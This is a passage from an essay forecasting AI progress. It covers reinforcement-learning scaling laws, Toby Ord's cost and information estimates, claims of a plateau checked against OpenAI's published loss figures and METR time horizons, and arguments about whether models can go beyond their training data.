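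The asymptote depended on the method and the model. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised *A* from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Longer reasoning during training and larger batches of problems also raised it. A larger model surpassed the smaller one's final performance with a sixth of the RL computing power. Most other adjustments mainly made the model reach the same ceiling sooner. A fitted ceiling, like the floor on pretraining loss, is therefore evidence about only one recipe, and a better recipe can raise it.

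*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* gives a reason not to extend such curves very far. The 2026 study fitted laws in two computer-game environments. The fits were accurate, but in one environment, Craftax, the best achievable performance did not follow a single log-linear law throughout training. The study argues that no scaling law will hold for arbitrary RL environments. Cheng and colleagues compared a sigmoid with a log-linear law, which has no ceiling, and found the two often almost indistinguishable over the range used for fitting. When they roughly doubled the computing power, a model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear law, while one trained on mathematics and code began to level off. Predictions were accurate for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning.

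In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord used OpenAI's published charts for o1 and o3 to estimate how much computing power gains from reinforcement learning (RL) require. On AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, using 100 times as much computing power for RL raised o1's score from about 33% to 66%. Using 100 times as much to answer the questions raised it from about 20% to 80%, a gain that would take 10,000 times as much computing power through RL. Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in RL improves performance about as much as letting the model reason three times as long.

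Scaling up RL was still inexpensive at first because it started so small. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training cost by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that RL had reached this point with Grok 4 in July 2025. Ord estimates that a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much RL computing power. He concluded in October 2025 that the cheap gains might last for one more tenfold increase.

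His slopes are much shallower than those of Khatri and colleagues. Their recipe had a *B* of about 2, which means that going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only four times as much computing power, after which the curve flattens. This may be because Khatri and colleagues kept the model and the problems fixed, while OpenAI presumably kept changing its methods and adding harder tasks between o1 and o3. If so, a long straight line like OpenAI's is made up of many short sigmoids, and extending it requires a steady supply of new problems as well as chips.

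Progress did not slow in the year after Ord's prediction. METR's time horizon went from about three hours for GPT-5.1 Codex Max to a working week for GPT-6 Astra. This doesn't refute his arithmetic about cost, because developers also improved their models in other ways. Kaplan writes that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. The mistake was to infer that there would be little further progress because more of the same would soon be too expensive. RL is not always expensive in absolute terms either. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports spending $2.6 million on RL for the larger of two models, in a single run on thousands of chips.

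### How little each attempt teaches

Ord also calculated how much a model can learn from each attempt. In pretraining, each token provides at most about 16 bits of information at the start and perhaps 3 bits once the model predicts well. In RL with a pass-or-fail score, the model may write thousands of tokens before it gets a single yes or no. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), Ord estimates that this kind of RL provides less than one bit per 10,000 tokens on the reasoning problems of that time, and less than one bit per million tokens on long software tasks.

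The exact amount depends on the success rate *p*:

bits per attempt = −*p* log<sub>2</sub> *p* − (1 − *p*) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*)

A right-or-wrong score carries 1 bit of information when the model succeeds half the time and only 0.08 bits when it succeeds 1% of the time. If Cheng and colleagues scored each of their 1.6 million attempts this way, the scores contained at most about 200 kilobytes of information, less than a typical phone photograph. So little information can noticeably improve a model with 14 billion parameters, which bears on whether RL creates new abilities or sharpens existing ones. It also shows that the number of bits is a poor measure of the information's value. Ord notes that learning whether a solution worked may matter far more than learning the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. Developers can also give partial credit, and *MiMo-V2.6* describes spending more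 computing power on the graders so that they return finer-grained scores.

Ord suspects that the main drawback of RL is a loss of breadth. Pretraining on everything people have written makes a model better at thousands of things its developers never thought about, while RL makes it better at what they chose to train. He recalls that DeepMind's programs learned individual Atari games to a superhuman level, but that training on one game usually made it harder to learn another.

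### Does it carry over to work that nobody can score?

Cheng and colleagues offer the most direct test. They gave the same mathematics training to two models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, and measured the effect on coding, knowledge, planning and general tasks. Both models got better at mathematics, but on many of the other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems improved Qwen's coding but did not help on every task. They propose that RL changes which strategies a language model prefers, and that a preference strengthened by mathematics training carries over to problems that look similar. This helps if the strategy suits those problems and hurts if it displaces the one they need.

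So transfer occurs but is unreliable, at least in models as small as these two. Both models also trained on one or two subjects, whereas a leading developer trains on thousands of environments at once, which leaves fewer kinds of work entirely outside the training. Khatri and colleagues found that joint training on mathematics and code gave smooth, predictable gains on both.

RL also doesn't strictly require an answer key. Kaplan lists being helpful and honest among the things that the RL stage teaches, and no program can verify those as it can a sum, so people or other models have to judge them. But judgement is slower, more expensive and easier to fool, so the earlier calculation about a faulty checker applies here too. Naam found a gap between METR's chart and ordinary work inside AI companies, which is what one would expect if relying on judgement were a serious limit.

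For a ten-year forecast, the most important open question about RL is probably whether skills learned on tasks a machine can mark transfer to other tasks. If transfer stays patchy, AI could become superhuman at whatever a machine can mark and still disappoint at management, law or teaching. But AI research is mostly programming and mathematics, so even an AI with such uneven skills might help solve the problem.

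### Longer reasoning at the time of use

Ord finds that when developers first turned ordinary models into reasoning models, most of the improvement came from letting the models write out more working before they answered. In his example, they wrote about 30 times as much. Reinforcement learning contributed a smaller gain when the length of the working was held fixed, and also taught the models to use the extra length.

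If 100 times the computing power raises the success rate from 20% to 80%, the odds of success rise sixteenfold, from 1:4 to 4:1, so each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the odds by about four. If that pattern continued, a question that cost $1 to answer at 20% reliability would cost $100 at 80%, $1,000 at 94% and $10,000 at 98.5%. Ord warns that some models level off below 80% however long they reason.

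A developer pays once to train a better model and can spread the expense over a billion questions, but a question that needs 30 times as much reasoning costs 30 times as much every time someone asks it. Ord notes that leading developers already spent more on running their models than on training them. People will pay this much for a proof or a new drug, but not for help with an email. Longer reasoning can therefore make AI able to do a task well before that reasoning is cheap enough to change ordinary work.

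Some of the computation doesn't have to be repeated. A model can reason at length about a problem once, a checker can confirm the answer, and the next model can train on the result and solve similar problems with less reasoning. Better training may also raise the level at which longer reasoning stops helping. Ord's exchange rate doesn't include this effect because he compares slopes in the middle of the curves, where they are nearly straight.

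### Learning from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the leading reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton accept much of the data argument and draw an optimistic conclusion from it. They think that human data is approaching its limit in fields such as mathematics, coding and science, and that imitation cannot take AI beyond what people already understand. They argue that future systems will learn mainly from their own experience. An agent would act over months or years instead of in short, separate conversations. Its rewards would come from measurable results, such as a student's exam marks or a material's strength, instead of a person's opinion of its plan.

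The main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for formal mathematics. It started with about 100,000 proofs written by people and used a proof checker to produce some 100 million more, about a thousand times as many. Checking a proof in this field takes very little computation.

The RL environments of 2026 are a step in this direction. *MiMo-V2.6* describes a single training run across many environments and agent harnesses (the software through which a model acts). A model trained this way learns from the consequences of its actions, but those consequences occur inside software built for training, and the episodes are short compared with the lifelong streams of experience that Silver and Sutton have in mind.

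Outside software, agents gain experience slowly. Copies of an agent can work in parallel, but training steps must run in sequence because each starts from what the model learned in the last. Cheng and colleagues' run took 200 steps. If every attempt were a month-long project, 200 steps would take almost 17 years, no matter how many copies were working. Khatri and colleagues let attempts lag up to eight steps behind the model, which might cut that to about two years, but each step would still need thousands of projects. Simulations run faster, but the agent also learns the simulator's errors.

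The outlook is better than these figures suggest, for two reasons. First, an experiment shows more than whether it succeeded. A failed chemical reaction still produces temperatures, spectra and by-products, and a model can learn to predict all of them, much as it learns to predict text. This largely avoids the problem of getting only one bit per attempt. Second, a century leaves time for many more experiments. A laboratory with 1,000 robots that each run one experiment a day would need four and a half years for 1.6 million attempts. That is a serious delay in a ten-year forecast, but by 2126 the laboratory could have run more than 36 million.

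### What limits each route

| Route | What it needs most | What is likely to stop it first |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting human text | Good originals and some computing power | The information in the originals |
| Generating and checking new text | A reliable checker | Hard problems, where wrong answers slip through |
| RL | Tasks of the right difficulty with sound scores | The supply of checkable tasks, then training cost |
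| Longer reasoning | Computing power for every use | The price of each answer |
| Learning from the world | Instruments, robots or people who let agents act | The speed of real events |

Only the first row depends directly on the amount of human text. A forecaster who expects a plateau within ten years because text is running out therefore has to argue that the other routes will stall too. The best argument for that rests on cost and the limits of checkable tasks, both of which could limit progress soon, especially if investors lose patience. Over a hundred years, cost is a much weaker reason to expect a permanent stop, because even slow declines in the price of computing add up. A price that halves every ten years falls about a thousandfold in a century. It is harder to judge whether checking will remain an obstacle. Cheaper chips alone don't make it possible to tell whether a new economic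 policy worked, and some of the results that would settle such questions take decades to arrive.

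## Checking predictions of a plateau against the record

People were announcing the end of fast AI progress before ChatGPT existed, so forecasters can now compare those claims with what happened, though many are too vague to check. In March 2022 the psychologist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, coined the phrase "deep learning is hitting a wall", which specifies no measure of progress and no date. Without these, there is no way to decide between Marcus, who can still point to things AI does badly, and opponents who point to things it has since learned to do.

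### Turning a claim into a prediction

Anyone can check a claim that states a measure, an amount and a date. Suppose someone said in December 2024 that progress was slowing. They could have made that checkable by predicting that the longest time horizon METR had measured would not double within a year. The longest was then 40 minutes, for OpenAI's o1. A year later it was 289 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, so the prediction would have failed badly.

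Whether a prediction of a plateau holds up depends heavily on the measure. OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly improved in 2025, apart from one expensive model, so a sceptic who had chosen that measure in December 2024 would have looked right for about a year. Because "progress is slowing" can fairly be read in more than one way, sceptics and optimists should both have to choose their measure beforehand.

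### Orion, "peak data" and GPT-4.5

The biggest round of plateau claims began in late 2024, when the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, had disappointed some of the employees who tested it. The Obsolete Newsletter, a journalist's newsletter about the AI industry, reviewed the evidence that November. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that Orion would probably be significantly better than the company's last flagship model. Orion was better than earlier models, but the improvement was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and it might not have been any better at coding. Employees and outside researchers blamed a shortage of high-quality data and said the synthetic text OpenAI used to fill the gap was making Orion too similar to the old models.

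Days later, Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever thought the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. His view carried weight because he had co-founded OpenAI and was perhaps the most influential advocate of scaling. The newsletter pointed out that he also had a stake in the question, because his new company, Safe Superintelligence, had far less money than its rivals.

In December, Sutskever said in a talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, that the field had reached "peak data". He compared data to fossil fuel and argued that pretraining as people knew it would end, because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet. In the second half of the talk, he suggested agents, synthetic data and longer reasoning as possible successors to pretraining, and he expected superintelligence eventually. He was not predicting a plateau, although some people quote "peak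 data" as if he were.

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. Some users liked its writing, but many struggled to see what justified a price per input token thirty times GPT-4o's, and by that summer OpenAI had stopped offering it to outside developers. According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, OpenAI's researchers judged the model mainly by its loss on internal code that they had kept out of the training data, because questions from public benchmarks often appear in that data. By that measure, GPT-4.5 was a real improvement on GPT-4o.

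The table scores four claims from that round, using OpenAI's loss figures and METR's time horizon.

| Claim in late 2024 | Measure | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Orion is a smaller step than GPT-4 was | Loss on OpenAI's code | Right: about 0.03, against 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 |
| Gains from scaling up pretraining have plateaued | Loss on OpenAI's code | Roughly right at OpenAI until early 2026, then wrong |
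| Pretraining as we know it will end | None stated | Open |
| Capabilities will keep improving, but more slowly than before | Time horizon | Wrong |

The last claim is the newsletter's own conclusion. Its author would not bet against further improvement but expected it to be slower than in the previous dozen years. But growth in the time horizon was speeding up while the press was reporting a slowdown. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's first report had already suggested a faster trend for 2024, though only six data points supported it. Later models confirmed the trend, with the time horizon doubling about twice as often as before. It grew about sixtyfold between o1 and GPT-6 Astra, in less than two years.

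The newsletter usefully lists what should happen if deep learning had hit a wall: investment in AI companies would collapse, sceptics would celebrate, governments would lose interest in regulation, and people would expect human-level AI later. Each prediction is another way to test the claim. Investment is the easiest to check, and it has not collapsed.

The newsletter's author also saw that the pessimistic reading might be wrong, because only the returns to pretraining seemed to be levelling off, and o1 could improve by thinking for longer. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, had told an audience that autumn that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds helped as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. The author's main worry was that such reasoning would cost too much to be useful. That was a sensible doubt, but prices were already falling quickly.

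The reporters were mostly right about Orion. But it was wrong to infer from one disappointing model that capability as a whole was levelling off, when OpenAI had already released an early version of o1.

### The loss figures of late 2026

For two years, outsiders had to judge claims about pretraining by rumour, until OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* on 22 November 2026 (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that pretraining amounts to training a compressor on a very large body of data, and that most other methods harness the intelligence this produces. He wants developers to share their log-perplexity (another name for loss) and to use it in common safety standards.

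OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase, held out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several values, and the figure for GPT-4.5 comes from oaoage. The right-hand column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave the correct next token.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
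|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| A recent model that produced major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |

These values aren't comparable with the Chinchilla law's floor of 1.69, which applies to other text.

Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for METR, fits two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures, excluding an internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast. Fitting lines with a movable break nearly always produces some change of slope, but a change this large is very unlikely to arise by chance.

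Even the slow rate of 0.022 a year overstates progress in the early years. From late 2022 to February 2026, it adds up to about 0.07, which is less than the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone, two models that OpenAI released under four months apart. After GPT-4, the loss was nearly flat. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, and GPT-5.5, from 2026, only matched GPT-4.5. People who said in 2024 that pretraining had stalled at OpenAI were right, and the stall lasted longer than most optimists admit.

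In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) takes the same chart as confirmation of what he had been saying for a year. The chart supports his claim for 2026. For 2025, its only support is GPT-4.5, which showed that OpenAI could train a better base model when it was willing to pay for one.

The steep fall since February may not last either. In the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) gives a mundane explanation that gw thinks METR should have included. In gw's account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then succeeded around March 2026 with a model code-named Spud. That model put two years of accumulated research to use at once, and OpenAI then had enough spare computing power to train several larger models in quick succession. OpenAI president Greg Brockman similarly described GPT-5.5 as the result of a two-year research effort, according to The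 Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been "surprisingly slow"*.

If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either of METR's slopes. Loss fell from 0.91 with GPT-4 to 0.76 about three and a half years later, an average of 0.043 a year. That is twice the early slope and a little over a quarter of the recent one.

The choice of rate affects the timing of a prediction in Pachocki's post. He expects further transformative capabilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, where the typical probability is about one half. Loss would fall from 0.76 to that range in five or six months at the 2026 rate, one and a half to two years at the average rate, and about three years at the early rate.

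But "transformative" is about as hard to score as "hitting a wall". Du (2024) found that on certain tasks, models do no better than guessing until their loss falls below a threshold. A small drop in loss could therefore give a model an important new ability or none. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI-risk writer quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. A forecaster can use the chart to estimate when the loss will reach 0.70, but has almost no basis for saying what a model with that loss will be able to do.

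### Why GPT-4o and o3 have the same loss

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss but score 22 points apart on Anthropic's capability index. This is partly because OpenAI measures loss on the base model, before any RL, and GPT-4o and o3 share a base model.

Measuring the loss after RL might not have helped much. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, each decided by one token. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will solve 12% of such problems. If RL teaches it to work more carefully and its accuracy on each step rises to 99%, it will solve 82%. But if only one token in a thousand is decisive, this improvement lowers the average loss by only about 0.0001. As Raschka puts it, pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets the model get at it.

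Anthropic's models show the same pattern. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan answered Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time. Only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss, according to oaoage, but their scores on the index were 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan thinks loss is an excellent predictor of how strong a model will be straight after pretraining. He objects to using it alone as a limit on AI development, partly because developers could respond by relying more on RL, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress.

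Programmers noticed improvements that did not show up in the loss. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI tools, felt that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had passed a threshold in late 2025 and could now solve many harder coding problems. Yet GPT-5.2's base model predicted OpenAI's code hardly any better than GPT-4's had.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that about half the progress in reasoning models with downloadable weights (35% to 75%, allowing for error) came without any improvement in loss. Ivanov took 19 of these models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and predicted each one's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, while the best models of this kind improved by 13.3 points a year overall.

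On those figures, capability would still grow at roughly half speed even if pretraining stopped improving altogether. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading companies' models, or that RL and longer reasoning would keep up that pace if they were the only sources of improvement. Still, anyone predicting a complete plateau needs to explain why gains from RL and longer reasoning would stop as well as those from pretraining.

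### One company's code as a test

OpenAI's chart is the most direct published evidence on this question, but Toby Ord suspects that its shape is an artefact of the measurement. Developers have been training models on more and more code, which would lower their loss on code even if they had learned nothing else. The held-out set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. And if OpenAI's models wrote some of the code in it, later models from the same family would predict that code unusually well.

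To test the worry about code, Ivanov measured the loss of his 19 models on code, on web text and on a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses were closely correlated, and the main result was much the same whichever he used. This makes it less likely that the 2026 drop was due only to extra code in training, but doesn't rule that out, because Ivanov had neither OpenAI's models nor its test set.

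Tokenizers may distort the early part of the chart. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the chart corrects for this. A tokenizer that fits more text into each token raises the average loss per token, because the same total loss is divided among fewer tokens. If the new tokenizer used 5% fewer tokens on this code, GPT-4o's 0.904 would be equivalent to 0.859 on the old scale, and a good part of the apparent stall after GPT-4 would disappear. The tokenizer change would not explain a flat stretch among later models that share a tokenizer.

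Another problem is that the chart plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see it plotted against the computing power used to train each model. Without that, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether its methods improved in 2026 or it simply spent far more. The difference matters for predictions of a plateau, because spending can't keep multiplying forever.

### The AI100 panel's case for limits

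Twelve days before Pachocki's post, the Stanford AI100 panel reported that scaling was running into limits. Its twelve members included Peter Norvig, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, gives the panel's two reasons: developers are running short of new, high-quality data, and computing power for the most advanced models costs too much.

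The argument from data is weaker than it was in 2024. Employees had blamed Orion's shortcomings on a lack of good data, but the loss of OpenAI's models later fell faster than at any time since GPT-4, with no sign that the company had found a new source of data comparable to the internet. The quality of data also depends partly on how developers prepare it. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) combined training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from each year, and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better datasets cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12, while better models and training methods cut it by a factor of 3.7. Some of the gain from datasets came from collecting more pages, but much of it came from extracting, filtering and selecting text more carefully.

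A pessimist can also cite that result, because it implies that past gains came mainly from data, and careful filtering can't keep improving the same pages indefinitely. The experiments were also tiny, the largest using 10<sup>19</sup> operations, one ten-millionth of the 10<sup>26</sup> that is a rough marker for the biggest models.

Cost is the stronger reason to expect a plateau. The panel says investment in data centres and chips is larger than in earlier booms and strains supplies of energy and fresh water. It finds no sign of AI's economic effects in national statistics or companies' returns, and concludes that AI "is not yet paying its way". If investors come to agree, they could stop the growth in computing power within a year or two, however much training text is left. The loss figures don't weaken this argument, and a steep fall in them would even support it if OpenAI needed very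 expensive training runs to achieve that fall.

However, the panel does not predict a plateau, because it expects other methods to take over. Kaplan attributes most of the gains in Anthropic's recent models to better algorithms, which suggests that this shift has begun. The same Stanford institute publishes an annual index of the field, and Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) describes AI's capabilities as advancing quickly. The two assessments are compatible, since scaling can hit limits without AI levelling off.

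Like Marcus's phrase, the panel's statement is flawed as a forecast because it gives no measure or date. A testable version might be that no developer will disclose a training set of more than 60 trillion tokens before 2029, or that OpenAI's loss on the same code will still be above 0.70 at the end of 2028. The panel honestly warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it, but this makes it even harder to say what would prove the panel wrong.

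### How much to discount the next claim

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a plateau will begin within three years, and then a well-known researcher announces one. If researchers are twice as likely to announce a plateau when one is coming, the odds go from 3:7 to 6:7 and the probability rises to 46%. If they are equally likely to announce one either way, it stays at 30%. The failed announcements since 2022 are a reason to treat new ones as weak evidence, so the next should move the forecaster only a little above 30%. The failures don't justify going below 30%, because a false alarm doesn't make a plateau less likely.

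The years that have passed without a plateau are a different kind of evidence. They count against a plateau, but less than people tend to think. As long as progress continues, every plateau claim so far will have failed, even if a plateau is due next year. The table gives the probability of no plateau in the four and a half years since Marcus's phrase, and of at least one in the next ten years, assuming that a plateau has the same chance of beginning in any year.

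| Yearly chance that a plateau begins | None in 4.5 years | At least one in the next 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 40% |
| 10% | 62% | 65% |
| 30% | 20% | 97% |
| 50% | 4% | 99.9% |

The record is strong evidence against a 50% yearly chance of a plateau and fairly good evidence against a 30% chance. It barely helps distinguish a 5% chance from a 10% one, though even 10% a year would make a plateau within ten years more likely than not. Earlier pessimists were sometimes right. Funding and interest in AI collapsed in the mid-1970s and again around 1990, after the field's leaders had expected rapid success.

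There are also specific reasons to think the recent pace could drop. In a late-2026 addition to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running LessWrong thread, the blogger nostalgebraist looks at Epoch AI's index one company at a time. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Because each company sped up once, nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale RL later than OpenAI did. If so, AI agents that help with research need not have caused the second speed-up, and a third would not automatically follow.

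*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, a LessWrong discussion from when Grok 4 was new, contains a similar argument. Developers were quickly raising the computing power they used for RL towards the amount they used for pretraining, which they could do only once. If the extra growth from this ended soon afterwards, it would bring the older trend forward by less than a year in total. More than a year after Grok 4, METR's time horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months, so the extra growth has lasted longer than this argument suggested it might. But a return to the older trend would be a slowdown, not a plateau, since the time horizon would still double every six or seven months.

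The next claim of a plateau deserves little weight if it rests on one disappointing model or on the scarcity of text, because the same inference failed in 2024. It would deserve much more if there were evidence that pretraining loss, gains from RL and performance on ordinary work had all flattened at several companies for a year or more, on tests where scores could still rise a lot. No one had such evidence in 2024, or has it as of December 2026.

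## Judging whether AI can go beyond its training data

In one version of the data argument, a system trained to imitate people can recombine what they have done but cannot originate anything, so even an endless supply of human writing would leave it at about the human level. If this is right, neither more computing power nor another century of the same methods would take it beyond that level.

### From Lovelace to continual learning

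The mathematician Ada Lovelace made the best-known early statement of this view in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever" to originate anything and could do only what people knew how to order it to do.

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing responded to the claim that a machine can never do anything really new. He argued that people can't be certain their own original work didn't grow from what they were taught or follow from well-known principles. He also rejected the claim that a machine can never surprise anyone, saying that machines often surprised him. He thought this claim rested on the mistaken belief that a mind sees all the consequences of a fact as soon as it learns the fact. Anyone who believes that will see no value in working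 out consequences, which is most of what mathematicians do.

Turing also proposed building a machine that learns, and noted that its teacher would often know very little about what happened inside it. Language models fit that description, and nobody orders their individual steps, so Lovelace's original reason no longer applies. The modern version of her objection replaces the programmer with the training data.

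Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, gives a more careful argument. People keep learning throughout their lives, and each new concept builds on earlier ones. A language model's parameters normally stop changing when training ends. The model can still read new material in its context window (the text available to it while it answers), but Byrnes doubts that it can build much understanding there. Suppose a model were trained on data without linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) or anything derived from it, then given several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer tricky questions that go beyond the books.

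The reason is that a model produces each token by passing the text through a fixed number of layers, one after another. A reader can't make sense of eigenvectors without first understanding matrix multiplication, and a whole new field contains long chains of such dependencies. Byrnes thinks these chains need more sequential steps than the layers provide. The model can write notes for itself, but it has to read them with the same parameters. A student who spends months on the textbooks changes as she learns, so she can understand notes that would have meant nothing to her at the start.

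A commenter on the post argued that a model could learn through RL to write explanations suited to its own early layers, so that it could immediately grasp what had earlier taken it many steps. The commenter also doubted that automating AI research would require inventing anything as deep as linear algebra. Byrnes answered that such explanations are just more textbook material. Nobody had tested the commenter's proposal at the time, though doing so would settle much of the disagreement.

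People inside the industry disagree too. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Ilya Sutskever regard the lack of continual learning as a major obstacle. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suspects the problem is easier than it looks, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Byrnes explicitly stops short of concluding that language models can't scale to superintelligence, and he expects somebody to invent a system that really does keep learning. Even if Byrnes is right, the obstacle applies to only one way of building AI, and developers may well adopt another within a century.

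### Making "creativity" testable

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished three kinds of creativity. Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a composer sets a folk melody to a dance rhythm from another continent. Exploratory creativity finds something new within accepted rules, such as a new chess opening. Transformational creativity changes the rules, as when mathematicians developed non-Euclidean geometry by giving up the assumption that exactly one parallel to a line passes through a given point.

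Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, turned these into mathematics tests, with separate training and test problems for each kind:

- **Exploring:** A model trains on counting the rectangles in an octagon, and the test uses a dodecagon.
- **Combining:** It trains on greatest common divisors of whole numbers and on the roots of polynomials, and the test asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials.
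- **Transforming:** It trains on problems such as how many five-letter words one can make from three c's, two a's and two t's. Going through the cases gives 130. The test allows *n* − 1 copies of each of three letters and asks for words of length *n*. The cases soon become unmanageable, but there is a short cut. With no limit on copies there would be 3<sup>*n*</sup> words, and only three of them, those that repeat a single letter throughout, break the limit. The answer is 3<sup>*n*</sup> − 3.

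In June 2025, small open models improved clearly at exploring after RL on the training problems, but only a little at combining and hardly at all at transforming. The test is useful because it separates abilities that a single score would mix together. However, counting everything and subtracting the exceptions is a standard classroom technique, much less original than inventing a new geometry.

*Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation* (Ord, 2024) describes a similar distinction geometrically. Suppose a lamp throws a patch of light on a wall one metre away, and someone measures the height of the patch's edge at several points along the wall. The heights fit √(*x*² + 1), where *x* is the distance along the wall. Estimating the height between two measured points is interpolation, and estimating it further along the same wall, beyond the measured points, is extrapolation. Ord uses "hyperpolation"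 for estimating the height on a wall two metres from the lamp, because all the measurements were taken on the wall one metre away.

Hyperpolation is possible here, although it looks impossible. The curve is a slice through the cone √(*x*² + *y*²) at *y* = 1. The cone's formula is simpler than the slice's because it has no arbitrary constant, which is a reason to guess that the cone produced the measurements. If so, the measurements along the second wall, at *y* = 2, should follow √(*x*² + 4). Ord suggests that quantum mechanics and non-Euclidean geometry likewise extended science in directions that existing ideas did not cover.

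The claim, often made by sceptics, that language models "only interpolate" is false if taken literally. According to *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (2021), the chance that a new example lies among the old ones falls towards zero as the number of features grows, unless the number of examples grows exponentially. If 100 examples vary independently in 1,000 features, a new example has about two chances in a billion of falling within the old range on every feature. Any model that copes with new inputs of this sort is therefore already working outside the range of its data.

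Ord's version of the worry is better. Real data tend to lie on a thin surface within the space of possibilities, and models often fail badly away from that surface. In 2024, Ord found it suggestive that no general-purpose model seemed to have produced a new result in mathematics or science, which was a fair observation at the time.

Ord also explains how a process with no insight can hyperpolate. Evolution got from single cells to eyes and brains by changing DNA at random and letting the environment test the results. This required a way to specify organisms unlike any that existed, and a test that rewarded the good ones. A language model can write any sequence of tokens, and a proof checker can test what it writes. Imitating the training data gives the search a starting point, which matters a lot because blind search is far too slow, but the search can then go beyond that data.

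### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

In a 2023 interview with Patel, Sutskever rejected the idea that AI trained on human text cannot surpass humans. He argued that predicting text well requires modelling the people and the reality that produced it. A good enough predictor could then predict what a person of exceptional insight would do, even if no such person had ever lived.

Predicting the text of a scientific paper can require more knowledge than writing it. A chemist who reports the yield of a reaction copies it from an instrument, but a model predicting that number has to work it out from the description of the method, which the chemist may have been unable to do. Predicting human text perfectly would therefore require more knowledge than any human has, so the training objective doesn't limit a model to human level. Training may still not take a model far above that level,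 because the model can reduce its loss in many easier ways, and the text often doesn't contain enough information to determine the answer.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, found that a model can play chess better than the people it imitates. They trained small language models on the moves of human chess games, leaving out players rated above a chosen limit. Models with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 both reached a rating of around 1,500. The first model's 500-point gain was large, since a player with that advantage over an opponent would expect to take roughly 95% of the available game points. A third model, with a limit of 1,500, did not exceed its limit.

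The models gained by avoiding blunders that human players make. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move and the rest divide equally among six worse ones. A model that reproduces those frequencies finds the best move 40% of the time, while one that always picks the most common move finds it every time. A setting called temperature controls which of these a model does. When the temperature is near zero, the model almost always picks the move it assigns the highest probability.

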